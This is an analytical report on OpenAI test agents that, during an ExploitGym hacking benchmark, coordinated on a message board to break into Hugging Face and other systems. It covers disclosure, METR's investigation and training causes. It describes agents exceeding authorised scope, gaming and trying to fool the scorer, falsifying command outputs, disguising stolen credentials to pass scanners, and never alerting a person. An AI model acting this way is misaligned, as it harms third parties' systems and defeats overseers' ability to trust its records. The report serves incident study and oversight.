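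By then outsiders had traced OpenAI's agents to a dormant German wiki and to RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' part in the RubyGems activity only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. If they are right, OpenAI had failed to notice its agents' part in that activity rather than concealed it.

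More reports came out within days. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico, and evidence that agents might still have been active in September. A day later, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a leak of user data. OpenAI had said in August that the July incident did not affect customer data, which conflicts with the reported leak only if the leak was part of that incident.

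One of the four cases OpenAI added to its list in mid-October also involved a government. A "highly persistent" internal model got past the access controls of a government statistics website in June and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI marked the case critical but did not name the website, and it did not immediately answer when Forlini asked.

In another of the four cases, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and spent money from the wallet. OpenAI discovered this in September. It found three of the four only in August or September, so it couldn't have disclosed those in July.

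Most of the 19 incidents date from May or June. The earliest is from January. In the latest, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. OpenAI decides which cases to list and which count as critical, so 19 is the number it has published, not necessarily the number that occurred.

### Whether OpenAI set the pace

There is a good case that OpenAI disclosed quickly. It took responsibility one day after making the connection, while its investigation was still early, and named a product it was selling. Hugging Face had not publicly linked the attack to OpenAI. Five weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report with several embarrassing facts that no outsider had found. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis based on records from OpenAI. OpenAI had promised in its first post to share more findings, before Reuters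 or anyone else reported on the delay.

But OpenAI couldn't have counted on staying anonymous. Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation and had gone to law enforcement, so an early admission was in OpenAI's interest as well as the public's.

The case that others pushed OpenAI to disclose information sooner is stronger for the period after 21 July. Reuters was the first to report the delay and the notes, and the first to name Modal. Hugging Face published the dates of the attack and a detailed reconstruction a month before OpenAI published its own. Outside researchers found the RubyGems activity and much of the May probing before OpenAI acknowledged them.

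OpenAI quickly admitted that the agents were its own but took longer to explain what it had overlooked. Pressure probably affected when it released some details and how it worded them, particularly on 28 July, but there is no direct evidence of this from inside the company. Its August account was still incomplete. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a question about them.

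## What outside investigators found about how the agents cooperated

Most of what the public knows about how the agents worked together comes from three people who studied their transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that agents handed out work, took over one another's projects and sometimes gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. They also found a lot of confusion and wasted effort.

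### Three visits to OpenAI

OpenAI at first offered the investigators two days on its premises. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

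The team began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out, and soon had about 285. On a second visit in early August, they tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching its records for the board's location. The team already had some of these. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them.

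After the second visit, the team still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days of visits, the team would have based its published analysis on less than a third of the evidence, and OpenAI would have chosen which part.

In six days on site, the investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but needed about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. OpenAI redacted non-public information and commented on several drafts, and METR responded to the comments with corrections and changes to emphasis and tone. METR's private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let it publish only 30, so METR had to paraphrase the others it wanted to use.

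### How many agents took part

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. The investigators studied only agents that had found the board, so their findings are little evidence of how the rest behaved.

The figure of 1,200 is fairly reliable because anyone with the records could repeat the text search that produced it. The figure of about 700 agents in the attack depends more on judgement. An AI model read the transcripts and counted agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, such as by searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so not all of the roughly 700 ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

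METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the last set of transcripts, 122 of the 1,196 agents, or about 10%, ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents may have been less likely to join the attack after finding the board, though both percentages are too rough to be sure.

When the attack began on 11 July, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them (at least 480) joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. Participation had been about 20% until an agent confirmed that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return its files. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. The rest of the 700 attackers, at most about 220, were mostly agents that found the board later.

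### From a request for help to a chain of command

The main board began when an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked for ideas. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything.

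The agents didn't think this would be enough, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They also expected it to reject an agent that had seen its flag too early, even if that agent later found a proper solution. Agents in this position called themselves "poisoned". Over the next two days, the agents cooperated mostly to find a way to make a cheat look like a genuine solution.

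On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and much more computing budget left. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over its research and posted a compressed file of notes listing what agents had already checked and which projects were under way. The successor read the notes, thanked PHASEONE10841 and began to direct other agents, although it was an ordinary test agent with no special authority from OpenAI.

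The coordinator reasoned that it should "not own everything" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, each asking the agent to do a piece of work and report back. METR estimates that it sent close to 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

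Its share fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over. It didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a message about a restricted dataset on the site that PHASEONE10841 had posted around the time of the handover. Another agent took up the search for a login and found working credentials a day later. During the attack, agents divided the work into what they called lanes. The successor sent some of them to look for a link between Hugging Face's network and the machines that hosted the test's targets. They found none, and the successor seems to have stopped pursuing the idea.

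Some agents therefore coordinated the work of others, but no single agent was in command. An agent gained influence by having a large budget, useful notes or a method that worked, but other agents could ignore it.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

With hundreds of agents on the board, they could easily overwrite one another's files or repeat one another's work, and they developed conventions to prevent this. The investigators counted how often agents used some of them up to 13 July:

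| Convention | Purpose | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed to a particular agent | Asking, answering and assigning | 24,778 |
| Mailboxes | Keeping one agent's or one topic's messages together | 19,504 |
| Files split into many short entries | Sharing notes and programs | 5,161 |
| Coordination messages, such as HOLD or CLAIM | Preventing clashes over shared work | 3,810 |
| Signed messages | Proving who had sent an instruction | 429 |

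The categories overlap, and the counts are approximate because AI models wrote most of the search patterns behind them.

Nobody designed the system as a whole. An agent made the first clear example of a personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July and announced it, but no other agent ever posted there. About five hours later, a different agent had trouble with the length of the main list and apparently came up with the same idea independently, though its mailbox filled slowly. A third agent then saw another mailbox of this kind and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

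HOLD meant that others should leave something alone, and VETO blocked a proposal. One veto ended an agent's plan to email the owner of a restricted dataset. In another case, a team had prepared a shared file that, under its rules, only the agent that owned it could change. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate with a spare copy weighed whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

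The rules often failed, too. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and treated their silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or hostile agent.

Agents began signing messages on 13 July, after one of them admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Until then, any agent could post under any name. A coordinator of that morning's attack on Artifactory published a public key, a string that others could use to check that later messages came from the same sender. Nineteen agents had published keys by the end of the day. The signatures helped only when agents checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signed instruction without doing so.

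Signing began about seven hours before Hugging Face locked the agents out, so it can't explain why that attack succeeded. But METR saw signs that agents arriving after 13 July rediscovered the board and adopted signing from messages that earlier agents had left, so conventions could outlast the agents that invented them.

### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Some of the information the agents wanted was available only when the scorer checked the result, after a run had ended, so an agent working alone could never see it. An agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. A faulty program could spoil the result of the agent that left it, and only other agents could benefit from the report because that agent would be gone before it arrived.

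Several agents tried this on 9 July. The successor to PHASEONE10841 later made it a priority and told the agents in charge to recruit others with little budget left. After many failures, one recruit succeeded on 11 July with help from about a dozen agents, and the agents learned the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other volunteers tried to crash the program they were supposed to break into, hoping the system would replace it with an easier version. If the system didn't replace it, they would have no target and would almost certainly fail their task.

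Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. An agent near the end of its budget had few other ways to use what remained, and a "poisoned" agent expected to fail anyway. One poisoned agent still had a very large budget but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Recruiters also pressured other agents. One agent promised to crash its target and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned, that the result could help hundreds of agents and that it should keep its promise. It seems to have given in, partly because it thought this was fair, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it went ahead. Some agents shared findings simply to help others, even though the findings had no value for their own tasks. The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

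The agents' vocabulary makes this sound more dramatic than it was. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", but every run was going to end anyway, and the volunteer was risking its score and remaining computing time. The agents' willingness to help also had limits. Shortly before it finished, agent 49903 removed its own reporting program because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

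These experiments still matter for predicting what groups of agents will do. A safety test of a single agent acting to raise its own score would miss actions that make sense only when other agents can use the result.

### How much the cooperation achieved

METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. This is clearly true of getting information from finished runs, and plausible for the attack on Hugging Face, where one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours and the agents could try many routes at once.

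By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the transcript check they were trying to defeat, so they could have submitted the flags they had worked out on the first night. METR says it can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The agents' research was often poor as well. Their containers sometimes crashed and restarted, and they wanted to know why, because a restart might load an easier target. One agent announced a pattern after seeing very few cases and told others to prepare for the next wave of restarts, which didn't come when predicted. Another tried to force a restart at a third agent's urging and never posted again. The others learned from this and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Later agents built a system that recorded when restarts happened, which is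 roughly what a competent human team would have done first.

### What the investigators could not check

Because OpenAI had locked away the internal research model, the investigators couldn't test whether its agents would still cooperate under different circumstances. This is a serious gap, because the records alone don't show how much of the cooperation came from a lasting tendency of the model and how much came from an impossible task and a board full of requests.

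They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attackers. Its reports were well over a thousand pages long. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to take the point of view of the agents it read about. When one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, its analysis didn't clearly identify this as deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

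METR warns that this bias could make the agents look more innocent, or their cooperation more impressive, than they were. It didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have. The team spot-checked what it could and says, correctly, that people couldn't have done the work in the time available, but that doesn't explain why it didn't give part of the analysis to another company's model as a check. Agents also made small falsifications to the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, and larger ones could have escaped notice.

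Message counts and quoted messages are strong evidence of cooperation because they don't depend on an AI model's interpretation. Explanations of why a particular agent gave in or took charge are weaker evidence, particularly where the team had left the premises and couldn't recheck the transcript.

Critics mostly blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the investigators. Some said nobody should call the investigation independent when OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same investigators back. METR concedes that its worry about discouraging other companies affected the drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The report contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, so the company's influence can't have been overwhelming, but readers can't tell how much that influence softened the emphasis.

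Critics also objected to the narrow scope of the agreement, which left out the events of May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR replied that it disclosed these limits and makes no claims beyond them. One critic argued that the team should have withdrawn when it couldn't study how the cooperation began. This objection is partly mistaken, because OpenAI wiped the board on 6 July and the team could follow how agents created a new one two days later. But the team couldn't establish whether the model had learned in training to look for such boards. Withdrawing would have been worse, because the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the messages.

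The two reports of 26 August also don't fully confirm each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the team's work for its report, and the team didn't see that report before publication or check its claims.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

The outside investigators began work after the incident. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The internal research model would never have been tested this way, since OpenAI didn't plan to release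 it.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether it occurs in tests or internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.
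- Transluce, a research group that builds tools for analysing AI agents, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores) and plans to test the company's monitoring.

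METR's new terms fix one of the biggest weaknesses of its August work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR can run versions of the model saved during training and set its own priorities within the agreed run. Apollo's publication terms are also clearer. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

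Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues, fairly given the terms, that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, had recommended continuous assessments of the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's programme starts with fixed projects, and none appears to focus on the security controls and permissions that failed in July.

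Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessor groups seemed to be really allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo's assessors hear from an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

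Von Arx's objection is strong given what happened before the attack. Some OpenAI staff had seen the message board, but the company says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know it existed. An assessor who could speak only to approved staff and couldn't read their messages might well have missed it too.

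## What the agents' written reasoning shows about their motives

On 21 July OpenAI explained the attack as a search for answers, writing that its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Five weeks later METR, which had studied the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted, concluded that most of them could already produce a correct answer. They hoped instead to learn at Hugging Face how the scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look like an honest solution.

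The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. A company can try to keep answers out of reach, but every test needs some kind of scorer, so agents that want to fool it have a reason to misbehave in any test they can't pass.

### Why the agents didn't submit the answers they had

ExploitGym generates its random-looking flags with a formula called a hash-based message authentication code, or HMAC. The formula combines a seed with details of the task and returns a string that nobody can predict without the seed. OpenAI's test used the default seed, and the benchmark's public code showed how to do the calculation. An agent raised the possibility of calculating flags this way within an hour of the first message on the main board. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its target and found that it matched the calculated one. By then, an agent assigned to attack *tagread*, the invented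 music program described earlier, could have calculated the flag without attacking the program.

The agents held back because they expected the scorer to check how they got the flag. Under their instructions, they would fail if they used anything but the specified flaw, and some had read in Wang and colleagues' paper that capturing the flag is "necessary but not sufficient". One agent warned on the board that a calculated flag "MAY FAIL CAUSAL SCORE".

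The agents were right about the published test, and *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) calls their belief "a well-founded inference from published documentation". But OpenAI had left the check out of its own version, so the flags the agents calculated would have passed on the first night. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face brought the agents "no improvement on evaluation score".

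Including the check probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents already believed it was there. Graber makes a similar point with a mean field game, a mathematical model of many similar decision-makers who each respond to the state of the whole group. In this model, an agent gains from attacking only if it thinks the scorer checks where the flag came from and if the attack could help it alter the record that the scorer checks. No agent attacks unless the group's confidence that the check exists is higher than

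$$\pi^{**} = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \psi + \varepsilon a \overline{M}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the danger the agents see in attacking, $\psi$ is how far a single attacker can alter the record, and $\varepsilon a \overline{M}$ is how far the whole group can. With invented numbers, if the danger is 1 and the other two terms add up to 4, agents attack only when they are more than 20% confident that the check exists. If a discovery raises that sum to 9, the threshold falls to 10%, and agents between 10% and 20% confident now have a reason to join. An agent certain that there was no check would never attack, since it could just submit the flag.

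Graber compared the model with METR's records of when each agent joined. The best explanation was that agents with different beliefs about the scorer responded to the same public discoveries, without needing to see others join first. The model can't show that this was the agents' motive, because it assumes that motive. It also doesn't cover the handful of agents that made the discoveries. But it shows that hundreds of agents could join within a day without copying one another.

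### Counting the motives

METR had AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. They tagged every motive they found:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's source code, information about the scorer or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts, from a private dataset | 89 |
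| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

An agent could have several tags, and the 100 agents had 367 between them. At least 86 had both of the top two, so the gap between 97 and 89 is very weak evidence of which motive was stronger. METR also had the model pick a primary motive for each agent. It chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

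This split is also rough, because an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy the attack or to look for clues about the scorer. METR thinks many of the 30% may have had reasons other than finding a solution. Graber adds that the two aims needn't conflict, since an agent that expects a strict scorer would also be reassured by a legitimate solution it could follow. In reasoning that OpenAI quotes, one agent acknowledged that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then added "Yet goal solution." The quote doesn't make clear whether the agent wanted a flag, a working attack or just a pass.

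An impossible task, though, had no honest solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. This supports METR's reading, because many agents were already confident that their task was impossible. The evidence isn't conclusive, since an unsolved task may still have a solution, and some agents hoped that somebody had found one. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers wanted to look for hidden logs from earlier agents that had worked on its task. It reasoned that even if all those agents had failed, the "logs could have novel exploration". METR says agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

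METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The 100 agents also weren't a random sample of the roughly 700 attackers. They joined after others had shown how to read files on Hugging Face's servers, but before any agent had run a command there. Agents that joined later may have had other reasons.

OpenAI's explanation fits the days before the attack better. On 8 July agents were already asking on the board for public material on Hugging Face related to their tests. The next day, the agent that broke into the container on Modal looked for an earlier run that might have solved its task. METR's count of messages shows a similar change. In the board's first hours agents mostly worked together on valid solutions, but by 10 July most messages were about ways to trick the scorer.

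OpenAI partly accepted METR's view in August. Its technical report still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which OpenAI calls reward hacking. But its blog post of the same day also says that many agents kept working on Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI calls this metagaming, which means reasoning about how a test works in order to score well on it. OpenAI and METR now differ mainly in emphasis, and METR's emphasis is better supported for the peak of the attack. The agents also put a lot of work into faking their own transcripts, which fits METR's emphasis because it would be pointless for an agent that only needed an answer.

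OpenAI's July description of "a rather narrow testing goal" is less well supported. In two thirds of the sample, agents showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials that the group could share, and one wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Many agents had begun collecting access because it might be useful to someone later.

### What the agents wrote about limits

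Many of the agents knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR often found such statements in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. The samples are too small to show what share of the 700 attackers knew they were exceeding their task, but they make an honest misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for the attack as a whole.

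Some agents wrote down why they carried on anyway. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, calling the message an "authorization". The HOLD rule was meant for avoiding clashes, but a third agent treated it as a guide to what was allowed. In METR's paraphrase, that agent noticed that no HOLD covered some cloud credentials and concluded that it was free to see what they opened.

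A few agents refused to take part. METR found one that judged the malicious uploads to be an attack and decided to stay out. OpenAI quotes two, one of which wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." METR's agent could be one of these two. OpenAI also says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but the message it quotes as an example shows only an agent declining to run code on Hugging Face. Graber counted 684 attackers, 28 of which stopped attacking before their runs ended. Some of the 28 may have stopped because they had qualms, but an agent could also stop because it had found nothing useful.

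More often, an agent's qualms changed one step of its plan. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing either because of the ethical risk, but kept investigating with its stolen credentials.

In the oddest case, agent 38148C blocked a plan to send a dataset's owner a polite email from a hijacked machine. It called the plan social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access. Yet it did not object to breaking into a company, and it appears to be the same agent that found the working Hugging Face tokens and uploaded the first dataset that exposed a server's secrets. Perhaps hacking seemed normal to it during a hacking test and writing to a stranger did not, but that is a guess.

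### Why no agent alerted a person

METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person about the hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. The search returned ten cases, and METR counts three to six of them as real. None of these agents ended up warning anyone.

The AI agent that analysed these cases gave three main reasons why agents didn't report the problem. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task. Some saw no way to do it. One of these recognised a "massive real HF security breach artifact" and then wrote, "We can notify? No user." Others took the problem to the message board. One agent that saw a private key in some logs recognised the emergency, but it raised the alarm with other agents, using the board to call for urgent containment.

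The second reason is weak because by then agents had internet access, an email login and the ability to publish on Hugging Face under other people's names. METR notes that even the agents that wrote about having no way to report didn't look for one. OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether they named anyone an agent could contact.

Fewer than one transcript in 200 contained even a passing thought of telling a person. The idea probably rarely came up, since many more transcripts would likely mention it if agents had often considered it and decided against it. This weakens the case for relying on agents to report one another.

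### Whom the agents tried to deceive

The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. METR found clear interest in tampering with transcripts in at least 20% of the agents it studied, and in about 50% under looser definitions. One agent proposed making a "sanitized fake trajectory", with no trace of the calculated flag, for the scorer to find.

The agents' best technique was to falsify the output of their own commands. On 9 July an agent shared a way to add invented text before a command's real output. Early on 11 July another agent found how to hide the real output altogether, and a few hours later a third replaced the program that ran its commands with a fake. In one test, an agent entered a command that should have printed the word REAL and then paused. It immediately got back SPOOFTEST instead, because the command had never run. In theory, an agent could have run a useless attack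 through the specified flaw and made the calculated flag appear as its result.

METR found falsified outputs in at least 96 transcripts, and all of the falsifications were small tests. But OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors use. METR's account is more convincing about the transcripts because it gives examples of altered outputs in them. OpenAI may have meant that no agent managed to change a record after it was written, which METR didn't see either, or that its scorers and monitors use logs other than these transcripts.

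Agents also thought a lot about how to get past automated security. One disguised part of a stolen credential because Hugging Face's scanner had rejected a file containing it. Another looked for internet addresses that would look like home connections. METR thought these efforts were mostly short-sighted and aimed at whatever was blocking the agent's next step.

METR found far less reasoning about deceiving people, and the examples were weaker. One agent titled its malicious change to Hugging Face's code "Draft: CI diagnostics", which would look harmless to an engineer. Another chose a stolen account that looked well established, to make its request for a dataset more likely to be approved. A third considered keeping a method off the message board "to avoid swarm and service patch", possibly so that no one would notice and fix the flaw. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence that agents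 tried to thwart human reviewers.

No agent seems to have falsified outputs with investigators in mind, which is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions. But a transcript that misleads an automated scorer will also mislead a person who relies on it, so METR's investigators had to check their own evidence for falsified outputs.

### What written reasoning can prove

There is good reason to take the agents' chain of thought seriously, because they don't seem to have written it for an audience. They went to great lengths to falsify their actions, but METR found no evidence that they tried to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer. At least one wrote down its plan to fake a transcript. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. METR doesn't know why, but suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning.

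Written reasoning is strongest as evidence of what an agent had taken into account. If an agent writes that the user authorised only the target server and then attacks Hugging Face, it can't have overlooked the limit. A stated plan is also good evidence when the agent then carries it out, as many agents did when they falsified outputs.

The written reasoning is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted. A model could have a general habit of breaking into whatever it can reach and write a plausible reason each time. Some transcripts fit this pattern, because agents often joined a project without working out whether it would help them. The vague hope of finding something at Hugging Face could be a real motive or a justification for what the agent was going to do anyway. When an agent questions whether a step is ethical and then takes it, the questioning is just as hard to interpret.

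Researchers could test whether the agents' belief about the scorer was the main cause of the attacks. They would give the same model the same tasks and tell some agents that any correct flag will pass. If those agents still attacked outside systems, the belief couldn't be the main cause. METR couldn't run this experiment without access to the internal research model, so the case for the scorer as the main motive depends on how well the agents' reasoning matches what they did. The two match fairly well. Besides falsifying outputs, the agents set up programs to detect the scorer when it ran, and some gave up their own runs to learn more about it.

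GPT-5.6 Sol's often uncritical reading of the transcripts is another source of error. The agents' notes are also so terse that METR marks parts of its own paraphrases as uncertain. A quotation shows that at least one agent wrote those words, so the doubts are greatest where METR reports finding little or nothing, as with alerts to people and attempts to deceive them. The classifier may have missed examples in those cases. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified outputs entirely, and the later search designed to find them missed those of the agent that had started the message board.

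## What OpenAI's review of training and its later tests say about causes

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. OpenAI also searched millions of rollouts (single attempts at a task) from training and testing for misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning, actions and final outputs. It found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour seen in the incident.

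Most of the resulting evidence is correlational, meaning that two things occurred or rose together. OpenAI also ran an experiment in which it changed the agents' set-up and measured how their behaviour changed. It also makes claims about what its safeguards would have done in July, which nobody can test directly. Outsiders have checked very little of this. METR's remit didn't cover the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained and used the internal research model. METR says it understands that the model was neither "helpful-only" (trained to comply with any request) nor built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. So OpenAI probably didn't set out to make a model that misbehaves.

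### Impossible tasks

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI. The other 700 tasks made up 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives the difference per task:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx \frac{0.0047}{0.0001} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Because the 93% figure is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

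The ratio of 47 is a fair comparison only if OpenAI ran all the tasks equally often, which OpenAI doesn't confirm. If it ran the unsolved tasks three times as often, the ratio per run would be about 16, which is still large. A bigger problem is that agents with unsolved tasks also ran for longer, which may explain part of the difference. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, so it has little time to find a message board. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's successful runs took 50 minutes on average, whereas some agents in July ran for days.

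The transcripts are better evidence that impossibility itself mattered. One agent started the main board after working out that its flaw could never expose the flag, because the program discarded the output that the flaw affected. METR also explains that this benchmark in particular led agents to Artifactory because its tasks concern flaws in existing software. A stuck agent often thinks of downloading another version of the program or looking online for a published attack, and Artifactory was the obvious place to try.

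It isn't clear how many of the tasks are impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's authors estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Their paper gives no percentage, so METR may have got the figure from them directly. That estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count, in which its models had found a correct answer to all but 22% of the tasks.

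The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted some tasks as solved when its models had not used the specified flaw. Its July version of the test accepted any correct flag, whereas Wang and colleagues rejected over 40% of GPT-5.5's flags because the model had taken another route. For their estimate to hold, between 10% and 23% of the 700 tasks OpenAI counted as solved would have to be ones that no model had solved through the specified flaw, which is plausible. But some of the 198 unsolved tasks may just be very hard. Wang and colleagues confirmed that they could trigger each flaw, but they knew of working attacks for only some of the tasks, such as those from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects attacks on Linux.

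Impossible tasks can't fully explain why OpenAI's agents went as far as Hugging Face, because other models responded to the same benchmark differently. In the published experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged a flaw unexploitable and stopped early. A few agents made the same judgement and then looked for a different bug in the target program, which breaks the rules of the task but stays inside the test. Wang and colleagues don't report that any agent broke out of the test. The comparison is imperfect because most of their runs lasted at most two hours, but it suggests that an impossible task only gives an agent a reason to look elsewhere.

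### Persistence

OpenAI's models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more they turned to forbidden methods. OpenAI compared agents at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model may write while working on a problem. Agents at higher levels were more likely to use the message board. Some could write far more than any of OpenAI's products allow.

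This is closer to an experiment than the 93% figure is, because OpenAI set the effort levels itself. If it spread them evenly over easy and hard tasks, the difference in participation must come from the effort level, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. On the broader finding, it says only that the chance of joining the board and the Hugging Face attack "could rise" with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning.

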